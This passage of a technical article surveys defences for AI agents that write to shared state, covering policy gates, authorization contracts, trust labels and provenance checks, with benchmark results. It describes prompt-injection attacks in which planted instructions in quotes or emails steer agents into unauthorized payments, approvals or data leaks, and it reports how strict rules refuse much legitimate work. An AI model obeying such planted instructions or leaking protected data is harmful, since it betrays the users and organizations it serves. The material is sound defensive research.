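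They also compared the gate with a verifier rebuilt from the description of another system, PolicyGuard. Before every write, a language model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the policy allows the write. On the airline tasks, this verifier reached a pass^5 of 38.0%, against 32.0% for the gate, a difference that could easily be chance. It made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations and raised the average time per conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. When they replaced the verifier's model with a local one, its pass^5 fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's. An organization that can't send its conversations to an outside provider would therefore have a stronger reason to choose the gate.

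The attack test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The banking part combines 16 user tasks with nine attack goals, and Yu and colleagues ran each combination twice, for 288 runs per condition. Attacks succeeded in 134 runs (46.5%) without the gate and in none with it, although the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of the runs with the gate. But AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after seeing how it affected runs without attacks.

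The most important banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. In eight of the runs with the gate, the agent responded to a planted instruction by paying someone from the history, which the rule permits. The rule also blocks legitimate work. Without any attack, task success fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, a drop that isn't statistically significant. With similar rules in a workplace chat system, it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because ordinary tasks there involve channels and links that the agent finds by reading, and the rules treat those the same as an attacker's.

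### Rules inferred from data and past behavior

A program can also propose rules by looking for patterns. The department's only orders so far are for 6,000 and 2,500, so a program might infer that every order is for at least 2,500. That rule would block order C at its correct price of 1,400.

*SemLoc* (2026) gives some idea of how common such accidental patterns are. It compares invariants that the tool Daikon infers from a program's successful runs with constraints written by language models, using both to locate bugs. Daikon produced an average of 78.0 invariants per program and the models 3.4, but the models' constraints ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs, against 3.8% for Daikon's. The models had an advantage because they also saw the failing tests. Still, adding Daikon's invariants to the models' constraints made the results worse for both models tested.

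For agents, invariants can come from records of earlier tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks tool calls that don't fit known legitimate executions, which risks refusing legitimate but unusual work. *AgentGuard* (2026) learns rules from reviewed failures of coding agents, so it can miss a kind of failure that hasn't happened before.

Language models have trouble inferring rules from data too. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) tested whether four models could work out *functional dependencies*. These are rules that one value determines another, for example that each quote number belongs to a single vendor. On complex cases, the models' average score for redesigning a database was 0.338 when they were given the dependencies and 0.205 when they had to infer them from sample data and business rules in prose.

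*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that methods for discovering rules from data work well for structure but less well for rules that depend on domain knowledge. The exception for cancelled orders is an example. In a year without cancellations, the data fits the correct budget rule and the flawed one equally well. If the department cancelled a large order and spent the money again, the total of all its orders, including the cancelled one, might exceed the budget, which would disprove the flawed rule.

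One precaution is to test inferred rules on data that the program didn't use to find them, as *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (2026) does. Kalumin and Deshpande suggest letting a new rule raise alerts without blocking anything, and making it binding only if the alerts prove justified.

### Testing a rule set

A rule needs some test cases that must pass and some that must fail, wherever it comes from. The table applies three test cases to the correct budget rule and to two flawed versions. In these cases, orders A and B are approved, and each new order is a draft.

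| Case | Should the verifier accept it? | Correct rule | Rule that also counts cancelled orders | Rule that counts only approved orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order for 1,400 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| New order for 1,800 | no | refuses | refuses | **accepts** |
| B cancelled, new order for 3,000 | yes | accepts | **refuses** | accepts |

Each flawed rule gives the wrong answer in only one case. A developer who tested only the first two cases would conclude that the rule that omits cancellations was correct.

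*Mutation testing* finds such gaps in the tests. The developer deletes one clause from the correct rule and runs the tests again. If the deleted clause is the condition on cancelled orders and every test still gives the expected result, the tests don't cover that condition. The third case in the table would fill the gap.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use mutation differently, to produce cases that a specification should reject. They make small changes to a correct program and collect the wrong outputs. One of their programming tasks is to sort every third item in a list and leave the others in place. A specification that only required the output to contain the same items as the input would accept every correct answer but also many wrong ones, so testing it on correct answers alone would never reveal the flaw.

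The best of six models wrote specifications that passed both kinds of test for 28.05% of 164 problems. That figure probably understates the models' ability, because accepting a case required a formal proof. Even for specifications written by experts, the best model could prove all the correct cases for only 30.49% of the problems. Budget rules are much easier to test because a developer can run them on each case.

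Planting errors in a rule set can also show how well a checker finds mistakes. In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract access rules from prose, then planted errors in those rules. Their checker caught 99.7% of 918 structural faults, but only 37.7% of plausible changes that gave someone too much access. These changes leave the policy well-formed, so structural checks have little to detect.

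Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose one invariant requires every new order to start as a draft and another requires every order in the record to be approved. Nobody can then create an order. Tests that check whether the verifier rejects bad updates won't reveal this, because a verifier that rejects everything passes them all. The developer needs at least one test that takes a legitimate order from request to approval. The compiler in NOMOS flags rules that set contradictory conditions on the same tool, but it checks for deadlocks only one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues built a file of two rules, each blocking the tool that would satisfy the other, and the gate loaded it without flagging the deadlock.

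The compiler uses recorded conversations to find rules that are well formed but wrong. It replays its rules over conversations that took place without the gate and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in a conversation that ended successfully. For example, a telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler had turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

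The replay flags a rule for a given tool when the rule would refuse at least 90% of calls to that tool. It would probably miss the flawed budget rule, which goes wrong only when an order has been cancelled and the remaining budget is too small to cover the difference. To find the flaw, someone would have to read the individual refusals and ask why the verifier had refused an order that the department could afford.

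## What a step is authorized to read, write and copy

Invariants apply to every write, regardless of who makes it. But a manager is allowed to change order C from "draft" to "approved" and the drafting step is not, even though both writes produce the same trial state. To tell the two writes apart, the verifier needs a record of who or what proposed each one and what that person or step is allowed to do.

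| Question | Answer for order C |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf does the step act? | the employee who requested the equipment |
| Which step proposes the write? | the drafting step |
| Which locations may that step change? | a new order, but not its approval |
| Which phase has the work reached? | drafting; approval comes later |

Limiting a model's tools only partly determines what it may read, write and copy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of software frameworks for building agents, distinguishes between deciding which tools a model gets and deciding whether a particular call is allowed with these values and for this user. If a framework gives a model a refund tool and accepts any well-formed amount and destination, the model is in effect deciding who gets a refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that developers should limit how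 much data a tool returns to the model and how much authority one agent can pass to another.

The user's identity matters because a model often works with someone else's authority. Suppose a vendor includes an instruction in its quote for the model to mark the order as approved. If the drafting step runs with the manager's permissions, the write succeeds. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses one party's authority for another's purposes. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces the problem in agents to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long.

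*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points to OAuth Token Exchange as a way to record who is acting for whom. Tokens issued under this standard carry the whole chain of delegation. *CAPMAS* (2026) allows an action only if every party in the chain has permission for it. Under this rule, the drafting step couldn't approve order C even at a manager's request, because the step lacks permission to approve it. An agent with that permission couldn't use it for an employee who lacks it.

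Permissions can also change as the work progresses. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the stage of the workflow, along with evidence, scope and budget, before it allows an agent's call. A separate model call prepares the rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions alone, so nothing the agent reads later can influence them.

### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Developers usually write such permissions in one of three styles. In *role-based* access control, each user has one or more roles, and each role carries certain privileges. NIST, the US standards institute whose researchers formalized the model in 1992, explains in *Role Based Access Control RBAC* that this saves administrators from listing permissions for every user separately. The purchasing department could define the roles "drafter" and "approver", but a role alone doesn't determine which order a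 drafter may edit, or when.

*Attribute-based* rules allow or deny an operation based on attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes conditions in the environment (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). For example, a drafting step might be allowed to edit an order only if the order is still a draft and belongs to the requester's department. NIST describes such rules as easy to set up but complex to manage.

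A *capability* is a reference that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The drafting step could receive a capability for order C and nothing that refers to order A. The usual alternative is an *access control list*, which is stored with each resource and names the users who may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that in practice these users are whole accounts, because a list of short-lived programs is hard to keep up to date. A step that runs under the manager's account would therefore get all the manager's rights. Capability systems distinguish between individual running programs, which suits a workflow whose steps may last only seconds.

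*AgentCap* (2026) combines these styles. It issues a token only after checking attributes such as the agent's trust level and where the arguments came from. It ties the token to a declared purpose, so the agent can't reuse it for an unrelated one.

### Letting a step add an order but not approve it

A single `add` at `/orders/C` also fills in the status. One way to protect the status is to list only `/orders/C/vendor` and `/orders/C/amount` in the write region. The verifier would then refuse the `add` because it covers more than those two fields.

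Adding the two fields separately also fails. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch* (Bryan and Nottingham, 2013) lets `add` create a missing field only inside an existing object, and order C doesn't exist yet.

One solution is to have an ordinary program create the order. The model supplies the vendor and the amount, and the program fills in "draft". Another is to keep `/orders/C` in the write region and accept only "draft" as the status from this step.

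The invariant that every new order starts as a draft isn't enough on its own, because once the draft exists, the same step could return with this patch:

```json
[{"op": "replace", "path": "/orders/C/status", "value": "approved"}]
```

Order C is no longer new, and the change from "draft" to "approved" is on the list of permitted changes because managers need to make it. If the write region still contains all of `/orders/C`, the path check passes too. The verifier needs a rule that this step may never write "approved", or a write region that shrinks to the vendor and amount once the order exists.

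Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard's write contracts by injecting 200 unauthorized writes into each of three systems. The share that reached the committed state was 68% in a plain shared memory, 52% in a shared memory with structured JSON, and 0% in PatchBoard. Unauthorized writes are often well formed, so the structured memory helped far less against them than against malformed JSON, where it reduced the share that got in from 81% to 23%.

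PatchBoard's result of zero is expected because the program compares every path with a list, but the result depends on the list being right, and a model writes the list. The kernel checks that the paths exist in the schema, but this doesn't show that the worker needs them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an overly permissive schema weakens the separation between roles.

### PatchOptic's contract

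Bai and Cai restrict what a step reads as well as what it writes. In PatchOptic, each step $s$ declares three things:

$$\mathcal{I}_s = (O_s, W_s, P_s)$$

$O_s$ is a *projection*, a function that turns the full state $x$ into the view $O_s(x)$ that the model receives. $W_s$ is the write region. $P_s$ is the *patch-source region*, the set of locations that a patch may read values from while the verifier applies it.

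When the view consists of fields taken directly from the state, $R_s$ is the set of locations the view exposes. Bai and Cai require $P_s \subseteq R_s$, so a patch can't draw on data that the step isn't allowed to read. In their prototype, the two regions are equal.

A sensible contract for drafting order C would include more than the model saw in the original example:

| Region | Locations |
|---|---|
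| Read region $R$ | `/request`, `/vendors`, `/quotes/Q3` |
| Write region $W$ | `/orders/C` |
| Patch-source region $P$ | the same as $R$ |

The model can now read that V9 is suspended and that the quote is for 1,400. It can't read the budget or the other orders, but the verifier still uses them to check the total.

A declared location covers everything beneath it. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the individual fields that exist in state $x$, and let $s \preceq \ell$ mean that location $\ell$ is either $s$ itself or lies somewhere under it. A declared region $S$ then exposes the fields

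$$S[x] = \{\ell \in \Pi(x) \mid \exists s \in S:\ s \preceq \ell\}.$$

The region `/quotes/Q3` includes `/quotes/Q3/amount`. It also includes any field added later, such as `/quotes/Q3/internal_notes`, without anyone editing the contract. Listing individual fields avoids this but takes more maintenance.

The rest of the contract consists of phase constraints, schemas, checks that the patch applies, invariants, and optional conditions to test before and after the write. In one of Bai and Cai's test cases, a patch violated a phase constraint by approving a marketing campaign and scheduling its delivery in a single step, before the workflow permitted that. If the phase is a field in the state, the write region has to exclude it. Otherwise, a patch could advance the work to the approval phase and then approve the order.

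Regions can depend on the data. A step might be allowed to edit "every order whose status is draft", which covers different locations on different days. Such a region needs care if the step can also write the status. Suppose a patch first changes order A from "approved" to "draft" and then lowers its amount. The verifier rejects the second operation if it works out the region from the state before the patch, but allows it if it recalculates the region after each operation, because the first operation has given the step access to order A.

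### Why move, copy and test need extra checks

A patch's target paths show most of its effects, but three JSON Patch operations also depend on data at another location or on data already stored at the target. Checking only where the patch writes is therefore not enough.

The `copy` operation reads a value from its `from` path. For order C, copying `/quotes/Q3/amount` to `/orders/C/amount` fills in 1,400 without the model having to retype it. But a patch could also copy a manager's salary into the order's description, where anyone who reads orders would see it. The model could do this without having seen the salary, by guessing its path, because the verifier has the full state and would fetch the value. PatchOptic therefore requires the `from` path to be in the patch-source region.

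Bryan and Nottingham define `move` as a `remove` at the `from` path followed by an `add` at the target. If the patch moved the quote's amount instead of copying it, order C would have the right price, but the quote would no longer have an amount. PatchOptic requires the source of a `move` to be in both the patch-source region and the write region. The drafting step may write only to order C, so the verifier rejects any `move` out of the quote.

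A `test` changes nothing, but its result depends on a stored value. Suppose the contract hides which vendors are suspended. A model could propose this:

```json
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/vendors/V9/status", "value": "suspended"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/orders/C/description", "value": "Equipment"}
]
```

A failed `test` makes the whole patch fail. If a patch tests whether V9 is suspended and then changes the description, the model can learn the answer from whether the description changed, without any operation that copies the hidden fact. PatchOptic therefore treats the path of a `test` as a read and requires it to be in the patch-source region.

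Under this restriction, workers can use `test` to make sure that the data they relied on hasn't changed, but not to check data they may not read. For example, the drafting step can confirm that the quote is still 1,400 but can't confirm anything about the budget, so the verifier has to check the budget itself.

### Delegation as restriction

One step may hand part of its work to another model. If step $A$ delegates to step $B$, PatchOptic requires

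$$R_B \subseteq R_A,\qquad W_B \subseteq W_A,\qquad P_B \subseteq P_A,\qquad P_B \subseteq R_B.$$

For example, the drafting step could ask a second model to choose a vendor. That model might get `/vendors` as its read and patch-source regions and `/orders/C/vendor` as its write region. It couldn't see the quote or change the amount. PatchOptic checks the narrower contract before it builds the second model's view.

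A developer can also swap one model for another under the same contract. The new model may produce different values for order C, but it can't read more of the state or write anywhere else unless someone changes the contract.

Some access tokens work on the same principle. *Delegation Without Trust* describes two kinds, macaroons and Biscuit, that any holder can restrict further but whose restrictions nobody can remove. According to *CAPMAS*, this makes it possible to narrow a macaroon at each handover without contacting its issuer. But narrowing doesn't determine which permissions the task needs. A step that passes on its entire contract unchanged still meets all four conditions above, because every set is a subset of itself.

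A delegating party can also take a permission back. In the method Miller and colleagues describe, Alice gives Bob access to a forwarder that passes his requests on to a resource, rather than direct access to the resource itself. She can later tell the forwarder to stop. If she does this after Bob's step has proposed a write but before the commit, the write should fail too.

Narrow contracts for individual steps don't prevent a leak that takes two steps. Suppose one step may read salaries and write an internal memo, and a later step may read the memo and write a message to a vendor. Each stays within its regions, but a salary can still reach the vendor. PatchOptic's rule for combining steps makes this easier to notice. If step $A$ runs before step $B$ and $\Delta_A(x)$ is the set of locations that $A$ actually changed, the combined read region is

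$$R_{A;B} = R_A \cup (R_B \setminus \Delta_A(x)),$$

and the combined write region is $W_A \cup W_B$. The memo drops out of the combined read region because the first step supplied it. The salaries stay in, and the message to the vendor appears in the write region. A person reviewing the combined contract would see both, although nothing in the formula forbids the combination. Bai and Cai also compare regions to determine which steps can safely run in either order.

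### How PatchBench tests the contract

Bai and Cai built a benchmark, PatchBench, to measure separately the effects of restricting the view and of checking the write. They wrote its 46 cases by hand: ten in finance, nine each in software and support, seven in medicine, six in science and five in marketing. Each case has a shared state, an instruction, a contract and an expected outcome. In 22 cases the system should commit the write, and in 24 it should refuse.

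Many of the cases are designed to provoke errors. The largest group, with 18 cases, tests whether a protected value can get into a public output or serve as a patch source. In seven other cases, the policy permits the use of sensitive data, so a system that blocked every sensitive value would fail them.

Every case ran under six settings:

| Setting | What the model sees | What the system checks |
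|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | full state | nothing |
| Schema Only | full state | structure of the output |
| FSM + ACL | full state | phase and write paths |
| View Only | restricted view | that the patch is well formed |
| Verify Only | full state | everything in the contract |
| PatchOptic | restricted view | everything in the contract |

FSM + ACL stands for a finite-state machine, which tracks the phase, and an access control list. It represents the conventional controls a developer might already have.

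OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the much weaker Mistral 7B each attempted the 46 cases in six settings over ten rounds, for a total of 5,520 runs.

To find leaks, a program searched the accepted outputs for protected values, including partial matches. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each match disclosed protected information. It also graded the content of the outputs, mostly on whether they included the necessary information without inventing or contradicting anything. An output passed if it scored at least 0.80 and had no confirmed leak.

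### What restricting the view achieved

| Setting | Runs with a leak, GPT-5-mini | Runs with a leak, Mistral | Accepted outputs that passed, GPT-5-mini | Accepted outputs that passed, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 31.5% | 23.9% | 60.9% | 56.0% |
| Schema Only | 25.9% | 19.6% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| FSM + ACL | 28.3% | 19.6% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| View Only | 0.7% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 57.9% |
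| Verify Only | 27.6% | 19.6% | 61.9% | 65.5% |
| PatchOptic | 0.2% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 69.0% |

With GPT-5-mini, leaks occurred in 25.9% to 31.5% of runs under the four settings that showed the model the full state, and in 0.2% under PatchOptic. On the 22 cases whose trap depends on the model seeing hidden data, leaks occurred in 50.9% to 59.1% of runs under the full-state settings and in 0.5% under PatchOptic.

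Nearly all of this improvement comes from the restricted view. PatchOptic's 0.2% is one run in 460 and View Only's 0.7% is about three, a difference too small to mean much. The remaining leaks all came from one medical case, in which the model added a diagnosis that happened to match a protected one the view had hidden. A restricted view can't prevent a model from inferring or guessing a secret.

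Verify Only ran the complete verifier, with the same rules as PatchOptic, and still leaked in 27.6% of runs. The verifier checks where a patch writes and which stored locations its operations read. But a model that has a secret in its prompt can write it directly into a permitted field, without using a `copy` operation. In the purchasing department, a model with the full state in its prompt could write the manager's salary into the description of order C as ordinary text. The verifier would accept this patch because the target path is permitted, there is no source path to check, and the description fits the schema.

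*DelegateGuard* proves that if an agent is authorized to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent leaks to that destination. The agent has permission to write there, so the system has to inspect what the agent sends or keep the secret away from the agent.

Restricting the view didn't reduce the quality of GPT-5-mini's work. Its average content score was 0.927 with PatchOptic and 0.925 in the unconstrained setting, so the higher pass rate comes mainly from the absence of leaks. The model also used 11% to 13% fewer tokens. With a restricted view alone, Mistral's content score fell from 0.862 to 0.837, mostly because it left things out. With PatchOptic its score was 0.884, but only accepted outputs were scored, so the verifier could have raised the average by rejecting some poor patches.

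### What checking the write achieved

Bai and Cai then examined runs in which a model acted in the wrong phase or wrote outside its region. An *unsafe acceptance* is a violation of this kind that no check caught. They also removed the model and submitted nine fixed patches that used `copy`, `move` or `test` on hidden locations.

| Setting | Unsafe acceptances per round, GPT-5-mini | Unsafe acceptances per round, Mistral | Hidden-source patches accepted, out of 9 |
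|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 3.1 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Schema Only | 2.2 | 5.0 | 9 |
| FSM + ACL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8 |
| View Only | 3.1 | 8.0 | 9 |
| Verify Only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| PatchOptic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

View Only almost eliminated leaks, but it did little or nothing to stop unauthorized writes. Every setting that checked the phase and the write paths reduced unsafe acceptances to zero.

Those zeros partly follow from the definition of an unsafe acceptance, which excludes any patch that passes the phase and path checks. The audit also included a case only in rounds where at least one of the settings with checks had reported a violation, so a violation that all of them missed wouldn't appear. The figures for the settings without checks may be somewhat high, because some of the unconstrained patches may have been legitimate. With GPT-5-mini, all 3.1 audited runs per round counted as unsafe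 in the unconstrained setting, while FSM + ACL showed the model the same full state and its checks accepted 1.0 of them.

The last column shows that phase and path rules can miss patches that copy data they aren't authorized to read. One of the nine patches copied a hidden deployment key, which gives access to a software system, into a public service-name field. FSM + ACL accepted it because the phase was right and the patch was allowed to write to that field. Those rules rejected only one of the nine, for an unrelated reason. The complete verifier rejected all nine because their source paths were outside the patch-source region. It did so even in Verify Only, where the model's prompt would have contained the full state, because what a patch may read is set separately from what the model may see.

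This test covers only attacks in which the patch openly names the hidden location. The verifier compares each source path with a list, so we would expect it to pass. The more useful finding is that ordinary access rules fail the test.

### Why PatchOptic blocked fewer traps

In one result, PatchOptic looks worse than Verify Only and FSM + ACL. With Mistral, it blocked only three of the 24 traps per round, while the other two each blocked six.

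The verifiers in PatchOptic and Verify Only make the same decision when given the same patch, but Mistral produced different patches in the two settings. When it could see the hidden value, it sometimes tried to use it in a way that broke a rule, and the verifier caught the attempt. Without access to the value, it often made something up or wrote something irrelevant in a permitted field, which the verifier's rules didn't prohibit.

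Among the accepted outputs for traps, nine per round contained an exact protected value in Verify Only and FSM + ACL, compared with none in PatchOptic.

A count of blocked traps is a poor measure of safety here, because a system can score higher by giving the model more opportunities to break the rules. But an invented value is still a bad write. If the drafting step can't see the quote and makes up a price of 1,800, no secret has leaked, but the order is still wrong. PatchOptic let 21 of the 24 traps through per round, which is a lot of unwanted writes, even with no secrets in them.

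### How far the results carry

PatchBench is small, and PatchOptic's designers wrote the benchmark's cases. Because so many of the cases encourage the model to disclose something, a leak rate of around 30% doesn't predict how often a model would leak in ordinary work. The ten rounds also add less evidence than the total of 5,520 runs suggests, because Mistral ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, and the number of leaks was the same in every round.

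The states were also small enough for the model to read in full easily, since a run used about 700 to 1,000 tokens in total. PatchBench therefore tests confidentiality and authorization more than the difficulty of working from a fragment of a large system. The token savings could be much greater with a full state of millions of words.

GPT-5-mini was one of the two models tested, and it also judged quality and leaks. If it overlooks a certain kind of disclosure when writing, it may also do so when judging. The initial search for protected values reduces this risk, but a paraphrase that matched none of the search patterns would not have reached the judge.

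Bai and Cai also trust the policy's author to get the contract right. If the author puts `/employees` in the drafting step's read region because it needs the requester's name, the model also receives the salaries, and a patch may copy them.

A contract can also be too narrow. If it left `/quotes/Q3` out of the read region, the model would have to guess the price or give up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring such systems by how often they refuse legitimate requests, how much they burden users and how much delay they add, as well as by the attacks they stop. For the 22 PatchBench cases that should commit, Bai and Cai attribute most of the refusals with Mistral to invalid patches from the model. But they wrote those contracts to fit the cases, and a department writing its own would probably get some regions wrong at first.

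## Checking where a proposed value came from

Suppose the drafting step now correctly chooses V7, an active vendor, and leaves the status as "draft", but enters the amount as 1,200 when quote Q3 is for 1,400. The schema accepts this because it allows any positive number up to 10,000. The budget rule also accepts the order, because commitments would come to 9,700. The harm comes later, when the invoice arrives for 1,400 and the department's real commitments turn out to be 9,900. Before then, another order for 250 would pass the budget check at 9,950 and take the real total to 10,150.

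One way to prevent this is to stop the model from typing the price. Once the draft order exists, the model names the source and the verifier fetches the value:

```json
[{"op": "copy", "from": "/quotes/Q3/amount", "path": "/orders/C/amount"}]
```

The patch-source region limits where a patch may copy from, but it doesn't force the patch to copy anything. The verifier therefore needs a separate rule that this field accepts only a copied value. It also has to check that the reference points to the right quote, since a copy from another quote would be equally well formed. Here the request cites Q3, so the verifier can compare the reference with that citation.

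Some values don't exist anywhere in the state, so the model can't copy them. If quote Q3 listed a unit price of 350 and the request was for four units, the model could cite the quote and the quantity, and the verifier would multiply them, get 1,400 and reject a proposed total of 1,200. Recomputing works for totals, dates and currency conversions, but not for a written summary, which has no single correct result.

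When a model types a number, the text doesn't show where the number came from. "1400" looks the same whether the model copied it from the quote, carried it over from another order, generated it without a source or took it from an attacker's email. Asking the model where it found the number only produces more generated text, which can also be wrong.

### Trust labels

A value can often legitimately come from several sources, some more reliable than others. Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, handles this by labeling data and carrying the labels along as a program combines the data.

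Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for agents. In the simplest version, each piece of data is either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). A value $v$ computed from inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ gets the label

$$\ell(v) = \ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n),$$

where $\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}$ and every other combination gives $\mathbf{U}$. In other words, the result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. If the purchasing office entered the unit price and a stranger's email supplied the quantity, the total is untrusted.

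Confidentiality works similarly. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both.

A write rule then sets how much trust each write needs. The rule for an order might require a trusted amount but accept an untrusted description. *SPA* (2026) is stricter and applies one requirement to all the arguments of a call, so it rejects the call if any argument has too little trust.

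Taken literally, these rules would prevent the department from using any quote that arrived by email. The department therefore needs a way to raise a label, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls *endorsement*. For example, a clerk could phone the vendor, confirm the price and mark the quote as trusted.

Labels are harder to carry through a language model than through ordinary code. You can see which numbers a program added, but a model produces its answer from everything in its context. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), developers can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. One untrusted email in the context therefore makes everything the model writes afterward untrusted.

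### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues and FIDES by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, avoid this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that makes the decisions. Both use the *dual-LLM pattern*, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) credits to Simon Willison. In this pattern, a planning model has access to tools but never sees untrusted data, which a second model without tools reads instead.

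Suppose the price for order C is in an email from the vendor:

1. The planning model asks for the email. The system stores the text as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the second model to extract the price from that variable.
3. The system stores the answer in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
4. The planner calls `create_order` with the new variable as the amount. The write rule requires a trusted amount, so the system refuses the call.

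If the email also contains an instruction to mark the order as approved, the planner never receives it, and the second model has no tool for carrying it out.

CaMeL works out the permitted steps from the user's request before it reads any data. FIDES lets the planner choose steps as it goes, and hides a result only when reading it would lower the trust level of the planner's context. FIDES can also restrict the second model to a narrow answer, such as yes or no. An attacker might still cause a false "yes", but can't fit an instruction into it. The answer's label includes its type, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

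Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without the narrow answers on 97 user tasks from AgentDojo, pairing each task with the attacks for its setting. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases the benchmark scored as attacks but the researchers judged harmless or misscored.

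The result of zero successful attacks depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a field they had trusted by mistake. A company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance.

The rules also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed with no attack:

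| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows the results when a system labels everything the model has read. On average, the ordinary agent's completion rate falls from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reaches 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beats the ordinary agent with rules by 16 points instead of eight. Many of the remaining banking failures are intentional, because the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

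*Agent-Sentry* reports a comparison with CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, and it took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for *Agent-Sentry*. These figures come from a competitor, and AgentDyn includes open-ended tasks that don't suit a plan made in advance. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that in AgentDojo's Slack tests, every model running under CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off. Either the separation of the two models was enough to stop the attacks, or the models would have resisted them without CaMeL.

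Trust labels also don't ensure that the content is correct. If text in an email causes the second model to return an empty summary, and the rules allow untrusted text in a message, FIDES will send the empty summary.

### Labels that spread too far, and influence without text

Researchers call the spread of unnecessary labels *label creep*. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs these programs put into a prompt had no visible effect on the model's output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request.

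Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, tries to identify such inputs from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text draws on each earlier part. A model can attend strongly to an input without using it, or attend weakly to an input that decides the answer, so Sightline learns from labeled examples which patterns indicate real use. When Xu and colleagues set it to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of them and let no attack through.

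The 1% figure is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it need not hold for an input that an attacker designs to look unused. If nearly nine in ten inputs affect the output, removing the rest can't unblock most of the writes that label rules reject.

Tracking only copied text would block fewer updates, but it would miss cases where untrusted text influences a choice. Suppose the model reads in an untrusted email that vendor V7 now handles all equipment orders. It picks V7, takes the identifier from the vendor list and copies the price from a trusted quote. Every value in the order has a trusted source and none was copied from the email, even though the model picked V7 because of the email.

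In an ordinary program, this kind of influence passes through a visible branch, such as an `if` statement. *SPA* has the model write its plan as a program like this and gives every step inside a branch the label of the data that the branch tested, but there is no such branch to label inside the language model itself. The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES covers data that passes directly between places, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Covering that would rule out almost any outside action after the agent had read something secret.

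### Recording the source of each argument

*Agent-Sentry* takes a less strict approach. It adds two required fields to every argument of a tool call. The model uses one to name the argument's source, such as the user's request or an earlier tool result, and the other to state whether the value is verbatim, derived or generated. The system removes both fields before running the tool.

The model may list the wrong source for a value, so the system checks the listed source against the text. If the model lists the user as the source of an account number, but that exact number appears in an untrusted email, the system treats this as a warning sign. A similar check would flag the typed 1,200 if the model listed quote Q3 as its source, because 1,200 doesn't appear in Q3. The system can't make this comparison when the model labels a value as derived or generated.

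A classifier then uses the pattern of sources to allow the call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the system checks whether sensitive values such as recipients are both familiar and from a trusted source. If the call is still ambiguous, another language model compares it with the user's request.

Checking where a value came from can settle cases that checking the value alone can't. In the test data, one email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list of permitted addresses would allow the attacker's emails if it included this address and block legitimate ones if it didn't.

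The developers tested a learned classifier and a simpler one built from hand-written patterns. They replayed recorded runs, first from their own benchmark of 5,380 generated runs, then from the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which neither classifier had seen.

| Test | Classifier | Legitimate runs blocked | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark | learned | 3.6% | 3.2% |
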